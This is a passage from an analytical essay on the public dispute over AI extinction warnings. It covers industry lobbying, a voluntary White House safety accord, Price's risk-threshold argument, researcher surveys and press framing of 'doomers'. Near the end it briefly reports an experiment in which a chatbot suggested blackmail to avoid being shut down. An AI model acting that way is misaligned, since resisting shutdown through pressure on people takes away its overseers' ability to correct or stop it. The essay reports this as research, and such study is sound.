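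The lobbying against state rules is capture in Dal Bó's broad sense, and arguably in the narrower one too, because it would have removed protections before anything replaced them. It does not support the idea that companies use fear to get their way, since they had stopped appealing to fear. But the change casts doubt on their sincerity, because it came when the government had become less interested in hearing about danger, even though AI was no safer than in 2023.

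Anthropic supported tighter regulation than OpenAI did, according to NDTV. OpenAI later backed some state laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. In its policy agenda, OpenAI describes these laws as emphasising transparency and public reporting on catastrophic risks, which are less demanding requirements than SB 1047's duty to prevent a catastrophe.

On 9 September 2026 OpenAI reversed its position more clearly. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called for mandatory national safety rules, with common tests, independent assessment and reports of serious incidents. He wrote that governments should agree on when developers must slow down or stop. He also endorsed four California bills and admitted that OpenAI had not previously supported some of them. NDTV reports that the company had lobbied against some.

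Critics close to the White House accused the companies of seeking rules that would protect their dominance and raise costs for smaller competitors. That is the classic form of capture, but Lehane's proposal does not fit it well. He wanted the requirements to apply only to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems, not to start-ups, and he did not want the requirements to become restrictions on open models. The largest companies would bear the costs of such rules. A growing competitor would eventually face them too, but that is a much lower barrier than a licence that everyone needs before starting.

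There are better reasons to be suspicious of the timing. California's legislature had already passed all four bills when OpenAI endorsed them, and Newsom signed two of them the same day, so OpenAI probably risked little by endorsing them. Lehane did not commit OpenAI to any particular bill in Congress. OpenAI was also preparing to sell shares to the public after a series of embarrassing incidents with its agents, so it had an obvious interest in looking responsible. Still, OpenAI has asked for binding rules, and the public can hold it to that request if it opposes the next serious bill.

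Twenty days later, on 29 September, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman signed a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it too, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control:

- Companies monitor what their models can do during training and use, and make sure that they do not break into other systems.
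- An internal team checks that this monitoring works.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks it as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The accord creates no legal duties, though according to its text, its measures might one day become law. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies understood "they have to self-police", according to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*.

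This looks more like what the critics predicted than anything else the companies have done since 2023. The firms that the rules should restrain will write the standards together, and a company that ignores the standards breaks no law. The reports list the dangers as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems, and do not mention discrimination or workers. But it is not clear that the companies talked the government into this. Trump already opposed new rules, and OpenAI had just asked for stricter ones. Lehane had also written that voluntary standards should complement the law, not replace it, so Brockman's signature was consistent with OpenAI's position.

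The guest list counts against the idea that the companies gained their influence by warning of extinction. Mark Zuckerberg signed the accord, although no leader of Meta had signed the extinction statement. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Satya Nadella of Microsoft attended without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Large technology companies seem to get political access whether or not they say their products might kill everyone.

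### The TESCREAL bundle

DAIR's reply to the pause letter had already blamed an ideology, longtermism. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres later extended the accusation to seven overlapping beliefs and movements, which they named TESCREAL after their initials: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Several of these involve the hope that technology will greatly enhance human beings or create superior minds. Gebru and Torres argue that the ideas behind the drive to build AGI are rooted in twentieth-century British and American eugenics. They believe that old prejudices remain widespread in the movement to build AGI, and that its members talk of "safety" to avoid accountability. They want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead. Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that the label can help outsiders notice assumptions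 that people in Silicon Valley share, but objects that Torres treats anyone who accepts one of the beliefs as if they accepted them all. *Against TESCREALISM* makes the related objection that one can discredit any idea by arbitrarily grouping it with bad ones. The label also does little to explain the extinction warnings, because it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to stop AI research, and the investor Marc Andreessen, who thinks that delay will cost lives. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because anyone who believes that AI might kill everyone within 30 years has reason to worry, whatever they think about the distant future. Brennan points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one.

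## The counter-charge that the critics dismiss catastrophe

People who took the extinction warnings seriously complained that critics questioned their motives and called the danger science fiction, but rarely argued that it was improbable enough to ignore.

The philosopher Huw Price made this case most fully. Price (2023) posted a first version in August, and the journal version, *Big bang, low bar* (2024), appeared the following May. He had been academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, so he was not a neutral observer. He mainly criticized the June 2023 *Nature* editorial against talking about an AI doomsday.

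### Price's principle

Price's rule is that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before we can safely ignore it. He suggested the slogan "big bang, low bar" for this rule and wanted it to be as familiar as "correlation is not causation".

A simple calculation, which is not in his article, shows how the probability needed to justify a precaution falls as the number of possible deaths rises. Suppose that a precaution's drawbacks are as bad as the loss of ten lives, and that it would remove a danger completely. If the danger has probability p and would kill L people, the precaution saves p × L lives on average. It is worth taking when p × L is greater than 10, which means when p is greater than 10 / L.

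| People who would die | Probability above which the precaution is worth taking |
|---|---|
| 200 (an airliner) | 1 in 20 |
| 1 million (a city) | 1 in 100,000 |
| 8 billion (everyone) | 1 in 800 million |

Price takes his own threshold from commercial aviation. He assumes about three serious accidents a year among about 100,000 flights a day, or roughly one in ten million flights. He offers this as a very crude upper limit on the risk to the whole species that we should accept from AI. Even at that limit, the expected loss would be 800 lives.

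His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven crew. Cold weather had made the O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, fail. Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the company that supplied the rockets, had warned his managers six months earlier. On the day before the launch, with freezing temperatures forecast, he and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous. The company first recommended a delay, but after a NASA official said he was "appalled", the company's managers overruled the engineers. NASA's management claimed to aim for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, but its engineers told the physicist Richard Feynman that the risk was about one in 100.

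Price concludes that we should listen to experts who warn of a new danger, especially when we don't like the message, and ignore attacks on their character unless these bear on their credibility. (By that standard, Google's managers also behaved badly over "Stochastic Parrots".)

He admits that the comparison is imperfect, since Boisjoly's team had designed the system they were worried about, while nobody has built AGI. NASA could have waited for a warmer day, but holding back AI for years might mean giving up a great deal. People also remember *Challenger* because the engineers were right, and launches that go well despite a warning don't become famous.

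### Who has to prove what

Price borrows from the philosopher Heather Douglas the argument that who has to prove their case depends on which mistake would be worse. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent person. Price thinks that wrongly dismissing extinction would be so much worse than worrying needlessly that the critics have by far the heavier burden of proof. Even an expert who sees no danger has to ask how likely they are to be wrong.

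He does not claim to know how large the risk is. He complains that *Nature*'s editors could not know either, and he calls their dismissal "little short of reckless".

This is a good argument against ignoring extinction altogether, but it does not establish how much attention extinction should get. Price also wanted people to work on present harms.

One objection Price answers is that the *Challenger* engineers had evidence for their estimates, while nobody has statistics on AI catastrophes. He replies that the engineers had no large trials to rely on, and that people who manage risks usually have to work with imprecise, disputed probabilities based on expert judgement. He adds that refusing to decide until better numbers arrive is also a decision. That is true, but the engineers knew which part would fail and in what weather.

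The other objection, "Pascal's mugging", is that anyone could demand anything by describing a sufficiently terrible disaster. It resembles the complaint in *Noema* about Pascal's wager. Price accepts that the worry is reasonable in general, but he thinks it doesn't apply to AI because the probabilities people claim are "very far from tiny".

His evidence for that is one 2021 survey, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for a movement that already took the risk very seriously. His whole reply depends on this survey, which makes it the weakest part of his article. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) sets a stricter condition for acting on such a calculation. We should first be confident that the probability is at least a certain size, and we should look for other dangers that would score as high by the same method.

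### Bengio's answers to objections

On 24 June 2023, Bengio published *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, a dialogue between a sceptic and someone who is worried. He wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry".

The sceptic argues that scenarios as uncertain as extinction should be ignored. Bengio answers that "uncertain" doesn't mean "unlikely", and that if a scenario is broadly plausible but vague, we should try to work out the details. The sceptic also asks whether anyone could have written rules for aircraft safety before the Wright brothers flew. Bengio says he used to think the same way, but that ChatGPT already had over 100 million users. He adds that licensing, audits and tests don't require knowing exactly what a future system will look like.

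He conceded that AI still lacked fundamental pieces and that superhuman AI might be decades away. "I actually hope so," he wrote. But companies were spending billions of dollars to find the missing pieces, and he did not see how anyone could rule out success within a few years.

Bengio also tries to break the risk down into parts that people can estimate separately. He asks readers for the probability of four statements, assuming that society and its laws do not change much:

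- A: within ten years, a medium-sized company will be able to afford to build superhuman AI.
- B: if so, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic.
- C: if A is true, someone will instruct it in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- D: if B or C happens, existing defences will protect us.

The risk is then roughly P(A) × [1 − (1 − P(B)) × (1 − P(C))] × (1 − P(D)). Someone who gives A 30%, B and C 50% each, and D 90% gets 0.3 × 0.75 × 0.1, or about 2%. If they give our defences (D) only a 50% chance of working, the risk rises to 11%, and if they give them 99%, it falls to 0.2%.

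The formula helps people see what they disagree about. LeCun would presumably give D a very high number. But the formula provides no evidence for the four estimates, and a small change in how someone feels about one of them can multiply the result by five.

### The Munk Debate

Two days before he published these answers, Bengio argued for the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" to a sold-out hall in Toronto. Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI* lists Max Tegmark as his partner and their opponents as Yann LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, the sceptic about language models' understanding.

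Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. The voting system failed at the end, so the organisers asked for the second vote by email. They first announced 61% for and 39% against, then corrected this to 64% and 36%. Although most voters still supported the motion, Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) records a three-point swing and a win for LeCun and Mitchell, because the winner is the side that gains support.

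Nobody knows how many people answered the email, so the swing may be due to chance. Munk Debates (2023) also reported that only 3 percent had changed their opinions. That does not follow from the swing, because many people may have switched in opposite directions and cancelled each other out.

The speakers' positions are more useful than the votes. Von Wendt (2023), who calls himself "heavily biased" towards Bengio and Tegmark, summarizes them in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*. By his account, Mitchell thought the risk was negligible and had no scientific basis, and that AI would remain less capable than people for a long time. She added that the subject took attention from real, short-term risks. LeCun expected superhuman AI to arrive eventually but thought people would make it docile and would not build it if it was unsafe. He also expected good people to have better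 AI than criminals.

LeCun compared the danger to that of an asteroid strike, which Tegmark put at one in 100 million. That is below even Price's threshold, so LeCun did argue that the risk was low enough to ignore. But his estimate requires near certainty that every developer will be careful. If there is even a one in 1,000 chance that he is wrong about this, and a one in 1,000 chance that catastrophe would then follow, the risk is one in a million.

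Tegmark thought the risk was above 10%. Von Wendt first gave Bengio's estimate as 10 to 50%, until Bengio pointed out that this figure was for superhuman AI, not extinction. He had got it from a show of hands among researchers at a workshop.

### What AI researchers answered in surveys

AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, provides much better evidence than a show of hands. Its October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), had 2,778 participants, all of whom had published in leading AI venues. One question was how likely it was that future advances in AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of our species. The 1,321 people who answered it gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public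 Event* (2026).

AI Impacts surveyed a new group of researchers in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 responses, a response rate of about 10%, and that 1,580 of the responses were usable. The median answer to the same question had risen to 10% and the mean to 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of the 1,489 people who answered gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

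The median doubled from 5% to 10%, but a fairly small change in opinion can cause that jump because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers. The mean rose by only about two points. The question also covers more than extinction, so someone who expects people to survive but permanently lose control of their future could give a high number.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how the 2023 survey framed the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that the researchers randomly assigned different versions of the question to test whether the framing affected the answers, and that the 2023 median was 5% or 10% for every version.

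The low response rate is a bigger problem, because worried researchers may have been more willing to reply. Even so, about 760 researchers gave a figure of at least 10% in the later survey. In *Existential Risk?* (June 2023), the AI researcher Andrew Ng passed on the computer scientist Chris Manning's claim that a "large, quiet majority" of the AI community did not share these fears. The surveys make that doubtful, but they cannot refute it because nine out of ten people didn't answer. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI.

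### Whether the probabilities mean anything

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to this kind of evidence in 2024 in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They argue that experts' probability estimates are not measurements and that governments should not act on them.

Narayanan and Kapoor consider three ways to justify a probability. The first is to use past cases. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk of an accident because many similar drivers have had accidents, but nothing similar enough to extinction by AI has happened. The second is to reason from a reliable theory. Astronomers have seen thousands of small asteroid impacts and can work out how often large ones should occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings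 dressed up as numbers".

Estimates of the risk of human extinction from AI vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting other events, spent months trying to persuade one another, but few changed their minds. The experts' median estimate for extinction by AI before 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%.

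Narayanan and Kapoor show that a good forecasting record is not enough reason to trust someone's estimates of rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same estimates but never goes below 1%. The second would overestimate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000, yet the error would hardly affect their overall score. Under a common scoring rule, telling the two apart would take about 100 million predictions.

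Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that the people who give estimates are not neutral. Many become AI researchers because they believe AI will change the world, and among AI safety researchers, a high estimate can be a sign of commitment. Selection can have a large effect. At a public event at Harvard on this risk, the audience's average answer to a similar question was 50.5% before the speakers began. But there is also pressure in the other direction, since few people want to believe that their own work might kill everyone. Narayanan and Kapoor mention that forecasters might also underestimate the risk, but don't discuss this.

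Estimates were no closer together in 2026. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists one researcher who put the risk of extinction at about 50%, with no time frame, and another who reportedly put it at 70% within three years if nobody regulates or slows development. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as estimating more than 10% within the next decade, but the article's summary says "this decade", which ends much sooner. Hinton told the BBC that 10% was "not an unreasonable estimate" and also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

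Narayanan and Kapoor seem right that nobody should treat 5% or 10% as a measurement. But an unreliable estimate can be too low as well as too high. The superforecasters' 0.38% is about 38,000 times Price's threshold, so even if it is far too high, the danger may still be too great to ignore. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus replied in *a case for nuanced risk assessment* that numbers at least let us hold people to account for their predictions about AI progress. That is a good reason to ask for forecasts of the next few years, but it does not do much to support forecasts of extinction.

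### Precaution has costs too

Unlike Price, Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, who must justify the probability behind them. They think a government should not limit people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can reject. Their main example, like one in the *Noema* essay, is a ban on releasing AI models openly. They also claim that restricting AI development would probably make extinction more likely, though they leave the argument for a later essay. A reader commented that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident that restrictions would increase it.

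Bengio's sceptic also fears that governments will put cameras around everyone's neck to make sure that nobody builds a dangerous machine. Bengio agrees that this would be terrible, and argues that authoritarian governments would also handle AI badly because nobody can correct their mistakes.

Price disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor less than it seems, because the risk needed to justify an action depends on the harm done by acting as well as on the size of the possible loss. Suppose that stopping AI development would cause ten million deaths, for instance by delaying new medicines, and would only halve the risk of extinction. Stopping would then be worthwhile only if the risk were above 10 million / (0.5 × 8 billion), or one in 400. The superforecasters' median is slightly above that threshold, and one in ten million is far below it. A very small risk can therefore justify research, testing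 and emergency plans without justifying a ban. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help whether the risk turns out to be large or negligible.

### Which critics the charge fits

The charge of dismissing catastrophe does not fit people who worked on something else. The fairness conference's June 2023 statement did not mention extinction, and a researcher who studies biased software is not obliged to estimate how likely extinction is.

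The charge is also unfair to critics who accepted that the danger was real but gave it lower priority. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan said that an AI system might one day wipe out humanity, and Janet Haven told the Senate that it was a risk. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) likewise puts more urgent harms first but says that developers must solve the alignment problem before they build generally intelligent systems. It also says that there is plenty of time, and that there is "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents could soon do research even at the level of a technician. That view now looks less convincing. A year later, the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could do the engineering for a research project, though they could not yet produce results that the original researchers accepted.

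Ng came closer to denying the risk, since he could not see how AI would cause extinction. But he respected Hinton and Bengio, felt obliged to keep an open mind, and arranged to talk to people who might explain it. Richards and his co-authors in *Noema* called extinction extremely unlikely but still supported some research on it. LeCun and Melanie Mitchell rejected the danger much more firmly, but they gave reasons that others could examine, though these fall well short of the certainty Price demands.

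The charge fits the *Nature* editorial, which contrasted "fearmongering" with serious discussion. It also fits much of what critics said in interviews and short articles that summer, such as Whittaker's "ghost story" and the "sci-fi" label that Raji, Mittelstadt and Wachter used. These phrases disparage the warnings without giving a reason to think the danger improbable. Bender and Hanna did give one, arguing that language models cannot understand or reason, but the danger does not depend on understanding.

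## How the press reported the dispute

Most people presumably learned about the dispute from the news and never read the letters or the critics' replies. During 2023 the coverage moved from the warnings to the critics, and then to a feud between "doomers" and "ethicists". That order is only rough, because unflattering stories about people who feared extinction began before the first letter. On 13 March, about two weeks before the pause letter became public, Bloomberg Businessweek published *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse* (Huet, 2023), which was about effective altruism and the circles around it. The article's introduction referred to "zealotry" and "alleged abuse".

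### The first reports

Several outlets named only one signatory of the pause letter, Elon Musk, in their headlines. Examples from 29 March include Reuters' *Elon Musk and others urge AI pause, citing 'risks to society'* (2023), The New York Times' *Elon Musk and Others Call for Pause on A.I.* (2023) and Axios' *Key lines from Elon Musk, others' call to pause AI development* (2023). Musk was better known to readers than Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell, but unlike them he apparently had no part in the text. The headlines made it easy to see the letter as a businessman's move against a competitor. When Emily Bender and others objected to the use of their research, Reuters called the letter a "Musk-backed campaign".

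Some reporters were sceptical from the first day. *Tech leaders urge a pause in the out-of-control artificial intelligence race* (2023), from the Boston broadcaster GBH, quotes a critic who found it "deeply hypocritical" of Musk to sign, given how hard Tesla had fought accountability for its self-driving cars. Under the subheading "Is this AI hysteria?", the article describes ChatGPT as "simply a text generator". It also reports that Gary Marcus signed without sharing other signatories' fear of machines that improve themselves.

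Geoffrey Hinton's resignation put the warnings on the front page of the New York Times on 2 May, under a headline about a man who warns of risks he helped create. The extinction statement came four weeks later. KSL ran the Associated Press report under the headline *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts say in new warning*, which is fair to the statement, but "experts say" leaves out that other experts disagreed.

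Roose mentioned the disagreement in the New York Times, but he quoted only Dan Hendrycks and Sam Altman, who had both signed the statement. Reporters normally quote the people behind a statement on the day it is issued. He gave the other side two sentences, writing that unnamed "skeptics" thought AI was too immature to threaten humanity and worried more about biased and incorrect answers. He also noted that Yann LeCun had not signed, but did not give LeCun's reasons.

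The Los Angeles Times treated the critics more favorably in *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023), using the rest of the headline to ask whether the warning was a marketing ploy.

### The Washington Post on students

On 5 July the Washington Post published a long article by Nitasha Tiku, which the Anchorage Daily News also ran as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). According to *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, the Post's subtitle said a "billionaire-backed movement" was recruiting students "to fight killer AI".

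Tiku investigated who was paying for research on extinction. Open Philanthropy, a charitable organisation started by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, had spent nearly half a billion dollars on training and supporting people to work on the problem. A new fellowship paid student leaders up to $80,000 a year, and clubs had started on about 20 campuses. She focused partly on Gabriel Mukobi, a 23-year-old who founded the club at Stanford. He had written that he would "funnel" the most promising students towards the field and avoid approaching "unaligned AI professors".

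This is much better evidence of organised influence than critics had offered when the extinction statement came out. It helps explain why so many talented students took up the subject. But it doesn't show the students were wrong, since donors also pay students to work on diseases. Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy told Tiku that his organisation had also funded work on pandemics when people regarded them as theoretical.

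The article contains little about the danger itself beyond a remark by Paul Edwards, a Stanford fellow who taught a class on human extinction. Asked whether AI could take over enough computers to end humanity, he said, "Not happening." He expected too many people to be involved in running things for another 20 or 30 years. He was more persuasive when he complained that the field's members reviewed one another's writing on online forums, so that "the academic world is being cut out".

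The article quotes Timnit Gebru once, briefly: "The conversation is just hijacked." One sentence then lists harms she had in mind, such as racist mortgage algorithms and the use of artists' work without pay. This is not unfair, since Tiku's subject was the student movement. But readers learned far more about the student clubs than about these harms, even though the article was critical of the clubs. If the extinction warnings did take coverage away from present harms, some of that coverage went to stories about how odd the warnings were.

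In *Washington Post article about EA university groups*, an Open Philanthropy employee thanked Tiku for letting the organisation respond to several points before publication.

### Rolling Stone on the women who warned

In August, magazines published articles by and about the critics. On 12 August, Scientific American ran an opinion piece by Bender and Alex Hanna under a headline about focusing on real harm "over the End-of-Humanity Hype". Rolling Stone published "These Women Tried to Warn Us About AI", which profiles five researchers.

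Gebru and Joy Buolamwini were already well known. The article also introduced readers to three others:

- Safiya Noble searched Google for activities for her daughter and nieces. When she typed "Black girls", she got racist pornography. Her 2018 book, *Algorithms of Oppression*, came out of that discovery.
- Rumman Chowdhury led Twitter's ethics team, which found that the site's software for cropping pictures favoured the faces of white women over those of people of colour. The team disappeared after Musk bought the company.
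- Seeta Peña Gangadharan studies people whom automated systems shut out. Her group interviewed an older Black woman in Los Angeles whom a scoring system had repeatedly refused housing, until she cornered a city official at a public event.

These stories were specific and often included someone who had suffered the harm, which most reports on the extinction warnings could not do. They were also evidence against the charge that AI ethics researchers only complained about other people's priorities.

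Rolling Stone India's contrast between the women and the men is less reliable. The magazine wrote that "the men who created" the new language models had now "cried crisis", and it treated everyone who signed the extinction statement as one of them. But many signatories were academics who had not released such a model, and women such as Shiri Dori-Hacohen and Marian Rogers Croak signed too. Chowdhury told the magazine that "doomers" tended to be rich, white or male enough to escape structural inequality, and so looked for problems elsewhere. That may describe many of them, but she gave no figures.

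The article quotes the extinction statement, then asks how "that risk" would have changed if people had listened to Gebru. This treats two different warnings as one, since her 2021 paper was not about machines taking control. If companies had followed the paper's advice, they might have built smaller models more slowly, which could have reduced both dangers, but the article doesn't make that argument.

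Hinton again ranked AI takeover above discrimination, but he also told the reporters why he had kept quiet when Gebru lost her job, which he had not told CNN. He said he had never dealt with her at Google and that colleagues he trusted disagreed about what had happened. This is a reasonable excuse for not taking her side on the details, though he could still have asked for a fair process.

### Three factions in the New York Times

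In September the New York Times published an essay by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders, reprinted on Schneier on Security as *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023). They divided the people arguing about AI into "doomsayers", who fear extinction, "reformers", who want to deal with harm already happening, and "warriors", who talk about national security and competition with China.

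The third group, the warriors, was a useful addition because arguments about China were influencing policy and fit neither side of the dispute between AI safety and AI ethics researchers. Schneier and Sanders also suspected that some warriors mainly wanted to make money.

They openly prefer the reformers, which weakens the essay. They support the reformers' case with examples such as biased policing and badly paid contractors in Kenya, but rely more on rumour for the doomsayers, such as what Musk "reportedly believes" about who should vote and what the investor Jaan Tallinn is "widely believed" to have said about climate change. They describe the doomsayers' fear as being about the "far-off future", although Hinton no longer thought the danger was so far off. Their main argument against the danger comes from the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who expects us to see such risks coming and have time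 to change course.

Altman signed the extinction statement, but the essay places him among the warriors. Schneier also signed it and later regretted doing so, which the essay does not mention. Because the essay sorts people by their presumed motives, two people who signed the same statement can end up in almost any faction. According to the headline, all three factions "crave power", but the essay contains no argument that the reformers do.

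*The “public debate” about AI is confusing for the general public* also divided the debate into three groups, but differently. Its "pragmatists", who worry about what powerful people will do with AI, include Gebru, Melanie Mitchell and Marcus. Grouping people by whether they signed the pause letter would separate Gebru from Marcus, because he signed it and she attacked it.

### Whether there was a "schism"

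In July 2023 Bender objected to journalists calling the dispute a "schism". She called the word ahistorical because it implies that the two sides were once a single community.

She was right about the history. The two fields had different founders and covered different questions, and they had never shared an organisation that could split.

The two-camp description holds despite this objection, because groups that were never united can still quarrel. Vox had described the "two factions" in August 2022, before either letter. *Can Humanity Survive AI?* (Lovely, 2024) reports that in the same month Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, admitted on Twitter that some people who worked on long-term AI policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider the immediate problems". The quarrel was real, and press coverage that left it out would have been incomplete.

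Press attention may have made the dispute worse. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023) wrote that the tensions had existed for years but became more noticeable with prominent media coverage, open letters and social media posts. They thought the perceived conflict still influenced how people framed debates about AI. They described AI ethics and AI safety as "two overlapping communities", which seems more accurate than "schism" or "camps".

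### People who did not fit

Sam Bowman is one of the people with ties to both sides. He signed the extinction statement and wanted more researchers to work on AI safety, but he had also done research on reducing algorithmic bias and reviewed papers for the main AI ethics conference, according to Lovely. A few people signed both the extinction statement and the fairness conference's statement. People like these did not fit a story about a feud, and the best-known articles of that summer do not mention them.

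The labels were awkward in other ways. Peter Singer and several other signatories of the extinction statement are ethicists by profession.

LeCun and Andrew Ng rejected the extinction warnings, but neither "ethicist" nor "doomer" describes them well. LeCun expected machines to reach human-level intelligence, which Bender regards as fantasy. The investor Marc Andreessen rejected both sets of worries, and his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 lists "existential risk" and "tech ethics" among the enemies of progress. Yet Tiku had introduced him in the Washington Post right after Gebru, as one of the "other skeptics". Gebru and Andreessen agreed that talk of extinction did harm, but she thought it protected the companies from regulation, while he thought it would lead to regulation.

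The two-camp story was also mostly American and British. The reformers Schneier and Sanders name all worked in the United States, and their essay mentions Kenyan contractors only as an example of people AI companies harm. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil between June 2020 and September 2023. All three newspapers tended to treat AI as unavoidable but its direction as uncertain, and they reported struggles over it among governments, companies, experts and citizens, a broader conflict than one between two groups of researchers.

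### What researchers have counted

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) analysed 5,846 English-language news articles that mentioned AI, published in the six months before and the six months after ChatGPT's release. Press attention to AI rose tenfold after the release. Journalists also wrote more about experts and political leaders, and associated AI more closely with danger.

Roe and Perkins (2023), in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, collected 671 British headlines published between 1 January and 30 May 2023 that mentioned AI or a chatbot. They sorted these by hand into themes they developed from the headlines. The monthly number rose from 38 in January to 195 in May.

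| Theme | Headlines | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Impending danger | 248 | 37% |
| Explanation or information | 173 | 26% |
| Positive capabilities | 89 | 13% |
| Negative capabilities | 77 | 11% |
| A journalist tries it out | 28 | 4% |
| Humour | 24 | 4% |
| Unclassified | 32 | 5% |

The first row includes headlines about other threats as well as extinction. One of the examples Roe and Perkins give is about Musk's warning of "annihilation", but another is "Rise of the bots! AI to put quarter of jobs at risk". "Negative capabilities" covers criminal uses and failures that had already happened, so it is the closest category to present harms. Its examples include a mayor who threatened to sue because ChatGPT wrote that he had gone to prison for bribery, and a chatbot that failed a philosophy exam. None of the examples concerns discrimination or badly paid workers.

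Warnings about possible harms outnumbered reports of actual harms by about three to one. This only loosely fits the critics' complaint, because the larger category includes fear of losing one's job to AI. The collection also ended on the day of the extinction statement, too early to include much coverage of the critics or the dispute.

Roe and Perkins found few differences between left-wing and right-wing newspapers, but their table shows some large gaps. "Impending danger" accounts for 47% of the headlines in the Times and 32% in the Guardian, while "negative capabilities" accounts for none in the Times and 14% in the Guardian. They also cite a 2018 study of 760 British articles, which found that left-leaning outlets wrote more about discrimination and privacy and that Musk was often the subject of headlines. Its author complained, five years before the letters, that the press preferred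 existential threats to more urgent and realistic dangers.

These figures can't settle Meredith Whittaker's complaint that people believed Hinton after ignoring women who had warned earlier. Hinton and Gebru are both experts, so a rise in the number of experts in the news doesn't show which of them journalists quoted. To test her claim, someone would have to count the people journalists quoted on AI's dangers, by sex and by employer. Testing the claim that extinction pushed present harms out of the news would require a separate count of stories about each. Schneier and Sanders, who remarked that many leading reformers were women or people of colour, also lacked a count and admitted that "we don't have a census."

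### "Doomer" as a political word

The nickname "doomer" was in use by May 2023, when Hendrycks complained to Roose of a misconception that there were only "a handful of doomers". By August, Rolling Stone was using it for people who warned of extinction, as were Bender and Hanna. In November it appeared in the headline of Alex Kantrowitz's article about the backlash against them. Lovely used it more neutrally in January 2024, as another name for AI safety advocates, though he also called Yudkowsky "the doomiest of the AI doomers".

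The word "doomer" obscures an important difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky expects everyone to die unless governments stop AI development, while someone who puts the risk of extinction at 5% thinks humanity will probably survive. Both are called "doomers", and Rolling Stone also used the word for Altman and Dario Amodei, who were building the technology.

In 2023, people who used the label "doomer" often suspected that extinction warnings helped AI companies. By 2026, some of the companies' allies were using it against people who wanted to regulate the companies. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that political funding groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology investors close to President Trump accused "doomers" of holding back American progress and promoting rules that would favour Anthropic. David Sacks, Trump's former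 AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, OpenAI's Chris Lehane and others blamed the doomers' rhetoric.

The article, from April 2026, is mainly about AI safety groups that pay or train people to make online videos. One of these groups, ControlAI, got about 8,000 views in total for the videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026, but 1.6 million for a single video that it paid someone else to make. Drew Spartz, who has his own channel, made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested that it could resort to blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video drew few views until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail he had found deep in the research paper, and then it reached 10 million. This is a strong example for critics who call the extinction warnings hype,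 although the experiment was real.

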